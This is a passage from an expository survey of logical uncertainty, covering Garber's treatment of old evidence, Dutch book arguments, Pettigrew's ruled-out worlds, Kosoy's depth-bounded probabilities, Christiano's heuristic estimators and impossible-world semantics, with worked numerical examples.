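1. Take a stock of atomic sentences, which the calculator treats as having no internal structure, and form all their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". T and E can be atomic even if each would fill a page when written out.
2. For any two sentences A and B formed in this way, add "A entails B" as a new atomic sentence, and again allow all combinations.
3. Count every assignment of true and false to the atomic sentences as a possible state of the world, and require coherence over those states.

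The reasoner must be certain of every tautology, meaning a sentence such as "A or not A" that is true on every such assignment. "T entails E" is atomic, so it is true in some states and false in others, and coherence allows it any probability. To make the new sentences behave somewhat like claims of entailment, Garber adds the condition

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

This condition builds in modus ponens, so anyone certain of A and of "A entails B" must be certain of B. Garber proves that a coherent reasoner can satisfy the condition and still be unsure of every entailment sentence, with one exception. If A is a tautology and B is a contradiction, the condition forces "A entails B" to have probability 0.

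The scheme relies on the difference between a true conditional and an entailment. Someone certain of E must be certain of the plain conditional "if T then E", which is true whenever E is, but can still doubt that T entails E. Garber therefore warns against inferring certainty about the entailment from certainty about the conditional, since every theory would then entail every known fact.

His condition fixes very little of the meaning of "A entails B". As he admits, "A and B" would satisfy it too. He lists further properties one might want, such as that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, but he leaves them optional because each addition brings the reasoner closer to omniscience. The language also cannot express that one entailment claim entails another.

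### When finding an entailment raises a theory

Suppose that Einstein is certain of E and gives T probability 0.2. He gives probability 0.6 to T entailing E on the condition that T is true, and 0.3 on the condition that T is false. A true theory may have no definite consequence for Mercury, and a false one may give the right answer by luck. Multiplying gives the probabilities of the four combinations of whether T is true and whether it entails E.

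| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| T is false | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

When he calculates that T entails E, only the first column remains, and the probability of T rises to 0.12/0.36, or 1/3. If he had found that T does not entail E, it would have fallen to 0.08/0.64, or 1/8.

The probability of T rose because the entailment was more likely if T was true than if it was false, and Garber shows that it rises exactly when this holds. If we swap 0.6 and 0.3, the same discovery lowers the probability of T to 0.06/0.54, or 1/9, without breaking any of his rules. He proves that some probability assignments produce a rise, but says he could find no illuminating account of when a rise is reasonable. For example, a biologist who learned that an arbitrary biological hypothesis entails Kepler's laws would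 not obviously have reason to believe the hypothesis more.

Richard Jeffrey tried to supply such an account in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983). In Eells's simplified version, the main substantive condition is that learning that T entails either E or "not E", without learning which, should not make T less probable. Together with Garber's condition, certainty of E, and the assumption that either entailment is possible but not both, this guarantees that learning "T entails E" raises the probability of T.

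Eells shows how restrictive Jeffrey's condition is. Suppose a scientist is certain of E and thinks T equally likely to entail E or "not E". If T entails "not E", T is false. So on learning only that T entails one or the other, the scientist can give T a probability of at most one half. Jeffrey's condition therefore fails for any theory whose probability starts above one half, as that of a theory with earlier successes might.

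Such a theory can still gain from the discovery. Suppose T starts with probability 0.6, each entailment has probability 0.1, and T has probability 0.9 if it entails E. Learning only that T has some definite consequence for Mercury would lower T's probability to 0.45, and then learning that the consequence is correct would raise it to 0.9. Eells describes an investigator in this position, who expects a precise prediction to fail and is all the more impressed when it succeeds. Jeffrey's condition is sufficient but leaves out cases that a theory of old evidence ought to cover.

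Glymour agreed that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence was the right thing to study, but he thought the interesting part was the nature of the connection and that degrees of belief were a by-product of it. Garber replied that Glymour's own theory of evidence needs some way to explain why certain connections raise our confidence and others do not. Both points seem fair. The arithmetic shows how an entailment can matter to a reasoner, but it matters because of the 0.6 and the 0.3, which the scientist has to get from elsewhere.

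### Hard tautologies and easy theorems

Garber's reasoner still has to recognise every tautology. Eells objects that some tautologies are too complex for anyone to recognise, so the theory requires too much. It also requires too little, because the reasoner may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", which a child can follow. That sentence depends on "for all" rather than on "and", "or" and "not", so it is atomic in Garber's language. A richer logic would not remove the problem, since any logic worth using has theorems that are very hard to find.

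He argues this further with pairs of sentences that have the same form. Suppose that T and E, written out in full, are complicated combinations of simpler sentences, and that a truth table would show that T entails E. Let A and B be two other sentences with exactly this structure inside the calculator's language. The reasoner must then be certain of "if A then B" because of its form, but may doubt that T entails E, although the form is the same. It is hard to see why someone who can see the first connection would miss the second.

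Meeting this demand also takes a lot of computation. A truth table for a sentence with n atomic parts has 2^n rows, so 100 parts give more than 10^30 rows. Faster methods work well on many such sentences, but nobody has found one that is fast on all of them. One can write the claim that a large number has no factor below a given bound as a truth-functional sentence about the binary digits of its possible factors. Anyone who immediately recognised every tautology could find the factors by trying one bound after another, and so read messages whose secrecy depends on factoring being hard.

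The same problem arises for the digit of pi. A finite calculation is a chain of elementary steps on zeros and ones, so the sentence "if each step follows its rule, the last bit is 1" is a tautology if it is true. Garber's reasoner must therefore be certain of the long sentence that describes the digit's calculation, even though it can doubt a short atomic sentence about the digit.

Garber's comparison with a hand-held calculator partly defends his approach. A scientist who enters five sentences needs a truth table of only 32 rows, and full knowledge of such a small language is a modest demand. This answers the worry about practical use but not the argument about sentences of the same form, because what the reasoner may doubt still depends on which structure they choose to enter.

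Eells finds the opposite fault in Hacking's rules, which judge each person by their own knowledge, so that someone who has noticed hardly anything has hardly any obligations. Eells suggests that a rational person must recognise simple logical facts, whatever their subject, but may miss complicated ones. Rationality might then come in degrees. He leaves the measure of complexity for others to define, and a good one would be hard to find. The length of the shortest proof is an obvious candidate, but a short proof can take centuries to discover. Algorithms for finite sets of sentences don't need such a measure because they fix the sentences or proof steps in advance.

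### What the bookmaker has to know

The best-known argument for the probability axioms is about betting. Someone who gives A probability p should consider 10p dollars a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $10 if A is true. If they give both A and "not A" probability 0.6, a bookmaker can sell them the two tickets for $12 and pay out only $10, so they lose $2 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and according to the argument, anyone who would accept one is irrational.

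Suppose a bettor gives probability 1/10 to the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and so will buy or sell for $1 a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true. If the digit is not a 7, a bookmaker can sell the bettor the ticket for $1 and never have to pay. If it is a 7, the bookmaker can buy the ticket for $1 and collect $10. Either way the bettor's loss is logically certain, so the bettor violates full coherence. But a bookmaker who has not computed the digit cannot tell whether to buy or sell.

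In the first example, the bookmaker needs to know only that exactly one of A and "not A" is true, which the bettor also knows. In the second, the bookmaker needs a calculation that the bettor has not done. A bookmaker who has seen how a coin landed can also take money from someone who has not, and nobody calls the loser irrational. Defenders of the standard argument answer that how the coin landed is a matter of fact, whereas working out the digit takes only logical and mathematical skill. Hacking treats the two kinds of ignorance alike and considers only bookmakers who know no more than the bettor about facts or logic. Logical induction similarly limits the traders who bet against the reasoner to programs that run in polynomial time.

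Eells replies that this makes it too easy to be rational. If bettors have not noticed that their probabilities conflict, a bookmaker with the same knowledge has not noticed either, so the argument applies only to people who know they are incoherent.

The reply shows that Hacking's axioms are stronger than his version of the betting argument can support. Suppose someone knows that A and B exclude each other, gives each probability 0.6, and has never added the two numbers. Hacking's axioms rule out these probabilities because the person knows about the exclusion. But the bookmaker may never have added the numbers either, and so may miss the chance to profit.

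One might also treat coherence as a matter of degree. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane have proposed measuring incoherence by the size of the guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets. Their 2012 paper "What kind of uncertainty is that?" discusses doubts about mathematics. A graded measure lets us say that one person is less incoherent than another. But if it counts every logical consequence, it gives a perfect score to anyone who is certain of a lucky guess at the digit, and a worse score to the careful person who says 1/10. It then measures distance from the truth about mathematics, which is useful but does not tell us which of the two reasoned well.

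### Pettigrew's surviving worlds

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the betting argument, helps to organise these positions. It applies to any set of worlds in which each world makes every sentence under consideration true or false. A person's probabilities avoid a guaranteed loss over those worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the worlds' truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the set contains only logically possible worlds, avoiding a guaranteed loss requires logical omniscience. Garber's larger set lets a person doubt entailments.

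The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, developing Hacking's idea, uses the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Some of these worlds are logically impossible. One of his examples has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

| What the person has learned | Worlds left | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Each lies between 0 and 1 |
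| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(A) and P(B) are at most P(C), and P(C) is at most P(A) + P(B) |
| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

At first the person may even give C a lower probability than A. The familiar laws of probability begin to apply as the person learns the facts that the laws depend on.

Pettigrew thinks logical learning takes two forms. Sometimes a person learns a sentence they had already assigned a probability, such as "T entails E", and conditions on it, as Garber proposed. At other times they rule out worlds directly, as when they notice that C is "A or B" without having had a sentence that says so. The Mercury example requires the first form, because if Einstein's worlds differed only over T and E, the discovery would rule out only the world where T is true and E is false. That world already had probability 0, so the probability of T would not change. Someone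 who doesn't yet understand what "entails" means needs the second form, because no sentence they can already assess would teach them its meaning.

Pettigrew argues that this norm still gives each person definite obligations, even though any logical truth could be one that somebody has failed to notice. He has often taught a certain law of logic and has checked it by truth table, so the norm requires him to be certain of it. He could still break the norm if some lapse left his confidence at one half, because ruling out a world and setting a probability are separate processes. His answer also helps Hacking against Eells, since it holds people to what they have ruled out even if they have not noticed a conflict.

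This norm still assumes some omniscience. A person obeys it only if their probabilities are a weighted average over the worlds not yet ruled out, and checking this is itself a mathematical problem. The check is easy for three sentences, but for a hundred sentences whose relations are unknown, there are 2^100 worlds to average over.

### Whether doubt about a theorem is a fault

Defenders of omniscience can grant that nobody achieves it. They treat it as the standard that perfect reasoning would meet, and people can fall short of it without being to blame. Someone who carefully adds a column of figures but makes a mistake has still got the sum wrong. Declan Smithies, who defends omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality, is associated with the view that the truth of a tautology is already a reason to believe it. On that view, everyone has sufficient reason to believe every tautology,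 including those nobody has noticed.

They also argue from accuracy, without mentioning bets. They score a set of probabilities by adding up the squares of their distances from the truth, so a lower score is better. Giving 0.6 to both A and "not A" scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true, while giving 0.5 to each scores 0.5. The second assignment is therefore more accurate in every possible world. Similarly, giving a theorem probability 1 scores better than giving it 0.5 in every logically possible world. Like the betting argument, this one leads to omniscience only if the logically possible worlds are the ones that count. Someone who has not found a proof cannot see that the theorem is true in all the worlds that count.

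Garber finds it absurd that the usual theory treats the two kinds of ignorance differently. He writes that it should be no more irrational to be ignorant of the least prime above one million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress. A defender of the theory can reply that anyone who knows what a prime is can find that one (it is 1,000,003) by thought alone, and that a mistake about it conflicts with things they already accept. Whether ignorance that thought could correct is also irrational depends on how much thought one can fairly expect. In Pettigrew's example, a student who has just learned the method of truth tables starts to test an unfamiliar formula. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure before filling in the rows.

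Pettigrew still requires omniscience of ideal agents, those with no limits on computation, processing or storage. To judge when ignorance is a fault in other agents, he uses a 1967 theorem of Good's. Roughly, someone who chooses by expected value never expects to do worse by looking at evidence first, provided that looking takes no time, effort or money. By the same reasoning, there is no good excuse for choosing in ignorance of a relevant logical fact if thinking uses none of these resources, but stopping early can be the better plan if it does.

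This gives Savage's bettor some of the guidance that Good's probability of 1/10 alone did not. Suppose that naming a digit of pi correctly wins $10. A guess is worth $1 on average and a completed calculation is worth $10, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than $9. But the bettor must judge the cost before starting, and deciding whether to calculate also takes time.

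## Working with a finite set of sentences and proof steps

Savage's bettor had to decide when to stop calculating, and that decision took time too. A program can avoid this difficulty by fixing its limits in advance. It can consider only a finite list of sentences, or only the contradictions that can be reached within a set number of proof steps. Its probabilities obey the laws of probability exactly within those limits but need not respect any logical relations beyond them. Hacking based the limits on what each person knows, and Garber let the scientist choose them, but a program needs a rule for setting them.

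### Local algebras and bounded depth

In a 2004 article about reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman works with a finite set of sentences and recognises a logical relation among them only if a proof that stays within the set establishes it. Sentences proved equivalent in this way count as one. This gives a finite Boolean algebra, a structure in which "and", "or" and "not" obey their usual laws, which he calls a local algebra. Its atoms are the most detailed descriptions it can express. Any weights on the atoms that add up to 1 give probabilities that are coherent within the algebra. A theorem can have a probability below 1 if every proof of it uses sentences outside the set.

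The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, limits the length of contradictions instead. She credits the idea to Benja Fallenstein. Every sentence s of a formal system starts with probability P0(s) = 1/2, as if a separate fair coin decided whether it was true. A whole number D, the depth of analysis, stands for the available computing resources, and the probability at depth D is

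PD(s) = P0(s | there is no contradiction of length D or less).

To find PD(s), one discards every outcome of the coin tosses that leads to a contradiction of length at most D, then calculates how often s is true in the rest. A sentence longer than D cannot appear in such a contradiction, so its probability stays at 1/2. If s is provable, making it false leads to a contradiction of some finite length, and PD(s) is 1 once D reaches that length. Likewise, PD(s) eventually reaches 0 if s is refutable.

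Kosoy also uses these probabilities to estimate numbers. Suppose a formula defines a number X between 0 and 1. For each k, "the k-th binary digit of X is 1" is a sentence with a probability at depth D. The estimate of X is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its digit's place value (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). If the first two digits are settled as 1 and 0 at depth D, and each later digit has probability 1/2 of being 1, the estimate is 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 0.625, midway between the smallest and largest values X could still have. When the system can decide every digit, the estimates converge to the true value as D grows.

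### Three sentences and ten digits

Take three sentences, A, B and C, with no known relations. The coin tosses give each of their eight possible truth assignments the same weight. The reasoner then finds that A implies B, and later that C implies A.

| Latest discovery | Assignments left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A implies B | 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
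| C implies A | 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The first discovery rules out the two assignments in which A is true and B is false, so A is true in two of the remaining six. The second rules out the two in which C is true and A is false, so A is true in two of the remaining four.

The fall to 1/3 is partly reasonable, since a claim with a doubtful consequence can fail in one more way. But every sentence has infinitely many consequences and is implied by infinitely many others, so P(A) depends on which of these the reasoner has found. Even trivial consequences change P(A). Let W be the sentence "A or Z", and assign truth values to A, Z and W by separate fair coin tosses. Finding only that A implies W lowers P(A) from 1/2 to 1/3. Also finding that Z implies W raises it to 2/5, and finding that W is false when A and Z are both false returns it to 1/2, by which point the reasoner has learned only what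 "or" means. Whether these changes die out as the reasoning continues is a separate question.

The ten claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" have 2^10 = 1,024 truth assignments. Each row of the next table starts again from all 1,024 assignments.

| What the reasoner has derived | Assignments left | P(the digit is a 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| At least one claim is true | 1,023 | 512/1,023 |
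| 7 excludes each of the other nine digits | 513 | 1/513 |
| No two claims are true together | 11 | 1/11 |
| Exactly one claim is true | 10 | 1/10 |

Good's 1/10 appears only in the last row. Hacking's axioms merely permitted that number, but the procedure can justify it, though only after the reasoner has derived that at least one of the claims is true and that no two are both true.

The third row is more troubling. A reasoner that happens to work through the exclusions involving 7 first will lower the probability of 7 from 1/2 to about 0.002, then raise it to 0.1 when it finishes the others, although nothing it found counts against 7. Kosoy's scheme avoids this if the notation gives all ten claims the same length, because the reasoner then reaches the exclusions at about the same depth.

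### The cost of checking coherence

Checking whether probabilities are consistent can take a lot of computation even for a finite list of sentences. In probabilistic satisfiability, a program receives a list of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", with a probability for each, and must decide whether any weights on truth assignments would produce those probabilities. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

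Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is at least as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, because if every probability is 1, the question is whether a single truth assignment makes all the sentences true. Checking a solution is quick because any coherent list of m probabilities can be matched by weights on at most m + 1 truth assignments. For example, 51 assignments and their weights are enough to show that 50 probabilities for sentences about 100 atomic claims are coherent, but finding those 51 may mean searching through 2^100 assignments.

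Computing Kosoy's probabilities takes more than this check, because PD(s) is a ratio of two counts, and counting all the assignments that satisfy some constraints is generally harder than finding one. Random sampling does not help much. A program that tosses a coin for each of the ten claims about one digit and discards contradictory results keeps about one result in a hundred. With 100 unknown digits, it would keep about one in 10^201.

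Kosoy compares D to a limit on memory for a machine that is allowed to guess. PD takes account of every contradiction of length up to D, whether or not anyone has found it. A reasoner that had these probabilities would be omniscient within depth D, and an actual program has to approximate them.

### What a relaxation gives up

Christiano's 2014 report *Non-omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* addresses this problem. According to the abstract published by MIRI, it offers a tractable algorithm (its running time stays manageable as problems grow) for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. Christiano says the main technical difficulty is relaxing the consistency requirements enough for a bounded reasoner to meet them, while preserving useful inferences and correct updating.

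A common way to loosen the laws of probability is to enforce them only within small groups of sentences. Given 100 sentences, a program can check each of the 4,950 pairs with a four-row table and make sure the tables agree on each sentence's probability. This takes far less work than a truth table with 2^100 rows.

Checking sentences two at a time doesn't detect every contradiction. Suppose the reasoner gives A, B and C probability 1/2 each and is certain that any two of them have different truth values. Each pair is consistent on its own. For A and B, for example, "A true, B false" and "A false, B true" each have probability 1/2. But no truth assignment makes all three pairs differ, because there are only two truth values. For each pair, a bookmaker could sell the reasoner a $1 ticket that pays $1 if the two sentences differ. The reasoner would pay $3 for the three tickets and get back at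 most $2.

Checking the sentences three at a time would expose this contradiction, but any fixed group size misses some contradictions that involve more sentences. A relaxed reasoner therefore has no guarantee that its beliefs are consistent, even over the sentences on its own list. This matters if the contradictions it misses affect the questions it has to answer.

In his report, Christiano also tries to explain how physical observations can be evidence about mathematics. He treats a mathematical theory as latent structure, an unobserved pattern that constrains what one observes. Suppose a reasoner has not worked out a product but sees several independently built calculators display the same answer. If the reasoner gives weight to the hypothesis that the calculators follow arithmetic, their agreement is evidence about the product.

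### Answers from a stated procedure

Anyone who accepts these limits can compute a probability by writing down the sentences, searching for contradictions up to the chosen length, deleting the truth assignments that contain one, and counting the rest. For ten claims about a digit, this takes a computer a fraction of a second. Two people who use the same list and limit get the same answer, and can trace any disagreement to a particular deletion. Neither the omniscient approach nor Hacking's axioms provide such a procedure.

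As under Hacking's axioms, one can also condition on the negation of a theorem, here while the theorem's proof lies beyond the limit. Kosoy uses this to compare the decisions an algorithm could make, at depths too small to prove which one it will make.

These advantages are considerable for a small, well-chosen problem. The objections concern how one chooses the problem.

### Where to stop and what to list

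There is no logical reason to set the limit at 1,000 steps rather than 1,001. A defender can reply that the limit measures resources, so a bettor with an hour should use whatever depth an hour allows. This justifies having a limit, but not measuring it in the steps of a particular proof system. Adding an already provable sentence to the axioms shortens some proofs without changing the set of theorems, so PD can change while D stays the same.

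Attention can also set the limit. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents a single state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to a condition under which the person is choosing. It requires coherence only locally, so successive batches of "obvious" logical information become available as attention shifts. The person can then maximise expected value in each situation without knowing every logical truth. The boundary is vague because what is obvious varies from person to person. Everyday judgments of rationality are vague in the same way, but a programmer would still have to specify what counts as obvious.

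A more serious problem is that the probabilities depend on which sentences are listed. Suppose a program lists Goldbach's conjecture, G, and 20 of its cases, and rules out every assignment in which G is true and a case is false. Only one of the remaining assignments makes G true, while 2^20 make it false, so G starts with a probability of about one in a million. Each verified case roughly doubles that probability. After all 20 cases, G has probability 1/2, the same as if the program had listed no cases, and this would also be true with a billion cases. The successful checks only restore the probability that G lost when the cases were listed, although the increase resembles learning from instances.

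A reasoner that extends its list of sentences or its proof depth must expect to revise the probabilities it has already assigned. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives the exact conditions that probabilities for a finite list must meet to be extended acceptably to the whole language without being changed. Assigning a probability of 1/10 to each possible digit does not meet these conditions, because full coherence rules it out.

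Gaifman does not regard this as a defect. The last part of his article stresses that personal probabilities shift with context, so considering different sentences can properly change them. This fits people well, since someone may be sure of a claim until they think of an awkward consequence. His defence is less satisfactory when the added sentence is "A or Z".

Another response is to include every sentence up to a certain quantifier rank, which is the greatest number of "for every" and "there is" phrases nested inside one another. Huang (2020), in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, considers languages with finitely many predicates and no symbols for functions or particular objects. Such a language has only finitely many rank-r descriptions of a kind of world, each specifying how up to r individuals are related, and every sentence of rank r or less is equivalent to a disjunction of some of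 them. One can therefore put weights on these descriptions instead of on truth assignments.

The number of descriptions grows very quickly with rank. If the language has just one predicate, a relation between two things, Huang's formula gives 4 descriptions at rank 1 and 2^512, a number with 155 digits, at rank 2. Some descriptions are also contradictory, and in general no algorithm can identify all of those. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) uses these contradictory descriptions to define probabilities that can differ between equivalent sentences. Two equivalent sentences may correspond to sets of descriptions that differ only in contradictory members, and if those members have nonzero probability, the sentences get different probabilities. The reasoner is therefore not omniscient, but it still doesn't assign probabilities to related sentences arbitrarily.

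Raising the rank exposes more contradictory descriptions, just as raising D exposes more contradictions through proofs. Huang notes that for every contradictory description, there is some higher rank at which all its more detailed versions fail a simple check of their form. This method still requires choosing the predicates and the rank, but not a list of sentences.

### Learning from solved cases

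Suppose a program lists 100 sentences of the form "this calculation outputs 1", each about a different large calculation. It finishes 90 of the calculations, and 81 output 1. If it has found no logical relations among the calculations, it can't rule out any combination of results for the other ten, so each remaining sentence keeps its probability of 1/2, though most people would put it near 0.9.

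The problem here comes from treating the sentences as fair coins, not from the finite list. If the 100 sentences are instead treated as flips of a single coin of unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next sentence a probability of (81 + 1)/(90 + 2), or about 0.89, of being true. The finite approach allows such starting weights, since any weights on the truth assignments are coherent before the reasoner finds a contradiction.

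But someone must then decide which sentences share a coin. If the program also lists each sentence's negation and puts all 200 in one group, exactly half of the solved cases will be true whatever the calculations output, so the program will learn nothing. MIRI considers working out what makes two claims similar to be part of the problem. Its researchers modelled learning from frequencies as an online task, in which a predictor observes many small computations and makes predictions as it goes. Their algorithm converges on good behaviour, but they could prove only very weak bounds on how long that takes.

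Combining this with the finite approach is difficult because a sentence can belong to several groups and have logical relations with sentences in other groups. Deleting contradictory assignments then changes the frequencies the shared coins were meant to represent, much as finding that A implies B changed P(A).

### Estimates that arguments can revise

More recent work still uses a finite amount of reasoning but does not require each step to be a proof. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) proposes studying heuristic estimators, which are programs that take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and return an estimate. When the arguments don't connect two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent and takes the expected value of their product to be the product of their expected values. Further arguments can move the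 estimate in either direction. One can treat a sentence as a quantity that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

Prime pairs show how such reasoning works. A number N near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. Treating N and N + 2 as independent gives about a 1 in 53,000 chance that both are prime. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 rather than the 1/4 that independence implies. This doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. Similarly, the chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3 rather than 4/9, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 35,000. Making the same correction for every larger prime brings it to about 1 in 40,000. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured this density in 1923. Nobody has proved it, but counts of actual prime pairs agree with it closely.

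This method replaces the arbitrary default probability of 1/2 with one based on what the reasoner already knows about the parts of a problem. It also gives more informative answers than deleting contradictions, because a program cannot infer from any short contradiction that primes near 10^100 are rare.

This approach still lacks a complete theory. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that an estimator ought to have and report that no existing candidate satisfies them. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid uses of independence without also accepting spurious arguments. In the example about primes, for instance, someone who presented the argument about odd numbers but withheld the one about 3 would leave the estimate too high.

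In 2024 Christiano, Neyman and colleagues proposed a further test, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The reasoner that gave 7 a probability of 1/513 plausibly fails a test of this kind, because it could foresee that the remaining exclusions would raise that probability. The researchers formalized the principle in several ways, but for two estimation problems they found barriers to building an estimator whose errors average to zero.

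The approach also depends on whether informative arguments are short enough to use. Neyman made a conjecture about this in 2025 that concerns reversible circuits, which here take 3n bits as input, return 3n bits, and always give different outputs for different inputs. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so there should be about 2^n such cases, or more than a million when n is 20. A circuit with no such cases would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

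The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts a suitable short argument for every circuit that has no such cases, but accepts no argument for 99% of random circuits. The argument need not be a proof, because the program may occasionally accept a circuit that does have such cases. Even if the conjecture is true, a short argument can be very hard to find, and a reasoner with only an hour would still have to decide where to look.

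## Giving probabilities to logically impossible worlds

A program that deletes contradictory truth assignments usually still has some whose contradictions it has not yet found. The finite approach treats these impossible assignments as ones still to be deleted, while Garrabrant's third approach, which uses logical counterfactuals, takes them as its starting point.

In their 2015 report for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein ask what an impossible possibility is and what prior a reasoner should have over such things. Soares gave the example of a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes, using fewer than 10^100 symbols. Anyone who can read the program can imagine it printing "proof found" or "no proof found". One of these outcomes is logically impossible, but nobody knows which, so anyone who gives some probability to both is giving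 some to an impossible outcome.

### Worlds as sets of sentences

In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows A if A is true in every world compatible with what they know. If all worlds obey logic, every theorem is true in all of them, so the person is logically omniscient. In 1975 he suggested adding worlds that "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives", even though logic excludes them. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of a world where Fermat's Last Theorem fails, which someone without the relevant mathematics may be unable to rule out.

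Veikko Rantala worked out the semantics. In an ordinary world, the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of its parts, so "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. In an impossible world, one stipulates which sentences are true, including complex ones. Such a world amounts to a set of sentences, and any set is allowed. It may contain A and B without containing "A and B", or contain both A and "not A", or neither.

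Each world gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a claim A, such as the claim that the googolth digit of pi is odd, P(A) is the total weight of the worlds that contain A.

| What the world contains | Weight |
|---|---|
| A but not "not A" | 0.4 |
| "not A" but not A | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Here P(A) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which add up to 1.1. If we swap the last two weights, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. In general,

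P(A) + P(not A) = 1 + (weight of worlds with both) − (weight of worlds with neither).

The sum is 1 if all the weight is on worlds that contain exactly one of the two sentences. Some of those worlds are still impossible, because only one of the two sentences about the digit is true.

Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows how freely probabilities can be assigned when impossible worlds are allowed. Suppose someone gives Goldbach's conjecture probability 0.8, one of its instances 0.5, and "1 + 1 = 2" only 0.2. They can put weight 0.2 on a world that contains all three sentences, 0.3 on one that contains the conjecture and the instance, 0.3 on one that contains only the conjecture, and 0.2 on one that contains no sentences. The same method reproduces any probabilities for any finite list of sentences. If every world must contain at least one of A and "not A", the only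 new restriction on that pair is that their probabilities sum to at least 1.

### How probability separates four treatments of omniscience

Impossible worlds are one of several ways to model a person who is not omniscient. Halpern and Pucella (2007) compare four of them in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*.

| Treatment | A person knows A when |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | A is on a list of the sentences they know |
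| Awareness | A is true in every world they consider possible, and they are aware of A |
| Algorithmic knowledge | a given program answers "yes" when asked about A |
| Impossible worlds | every world they consider possible, including the impossible ones, contains A |

The four treatments are equally expressive for knowledge alone. Each can model a person who knows exactly a given finite set of sentences, however strange, together with any consistent set of facts about the actual world. One can write the sentences on the list, program the algorithm to return "yes" only for them, or let the person consider a single impossible world that contains only them. In the awareness model, one can let the person consider no world possible. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds they consider possible, because there are none, so awareness alone determines what they know.

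Adding probability rules out this trick, since the weights must add up to 1 and at least one world must therefore have positive weight. The worlds in an awareness model all obey logic, so the probabilities obey the usual laws. Equivalent sentences get the same probability, and every theorem gets probability 1, even if the person is unaware of it. In the impossible-worlds model, the only general constraint on a sentence's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. Halpern and Pucella leave the syntactic and algorithmic treatments out of this comparison because neither uses worlds to define knowledge.

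They also ask which treatment suits which kind of ignorance. If we know what program a codebreaker uses, algorithmic knowledge describes what she can read. If we care only whether she has read a message, awareness is enough. They argue for impossible worlds with the example of Alice, who does not know whether a large number n is prime. If n is in fact prime, an awareness model can have just one world, in which n is prime and Alice is unaware of it. This correctly implies that she cannot work out that n is prime, but it omits that she thinks n might be composite. With impossible worlds, she can consider one world where n is prime and another where it is not.

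If n is composite, two smaller numbers multiply to give n, so it is hard to see how an impossible world with ordinary multiplication could also contain the sentence "n is prime". Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe worlds by a few conditions rather than picturing them in full. If Alice cares about k numbers, we can take 2^k worlds with ordinary arithmetic, one for each way of labelling those numbers "prime" or "not prime". A simple test then removes the clearly impossible worlds. It might establish that 3 is prime without determining whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. As Alice calculates, the test becomes stricter, much as Pettigrew's reasoner rules out worlds by thinking.

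Such descriptions can also contain contradictions that go unnoticed. In another of their examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members from playing. Someone who builds worlds by applying these rules will include a world where a woman is both a student and a faculty member, and that world contains both "she is permitted" and "she is not permitted".

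Halpern and Pucella remark that philosophers had discussed at length what impossible worlds are but had paid much less attention to how to generate them. One earlier proposal was Rantala's urn models, which Hintikka favoured. Checking a sentence such as "for every number there is a larger one" is like drawing two objects from an urn in turn. In an ordinary model the contents of the urn stay the same between draws, but in an urn model they may change. Someone who considers only a few draws may not notice the change.

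### How much logic to build in

If an impossible world can be any set of sentences, a reasoner can be certain of "A and B" while giving A probability 0. Solaki objects that this describes someone who fails at even trivial inferences, and that it doesn't explain why people make some inferences and miss others.

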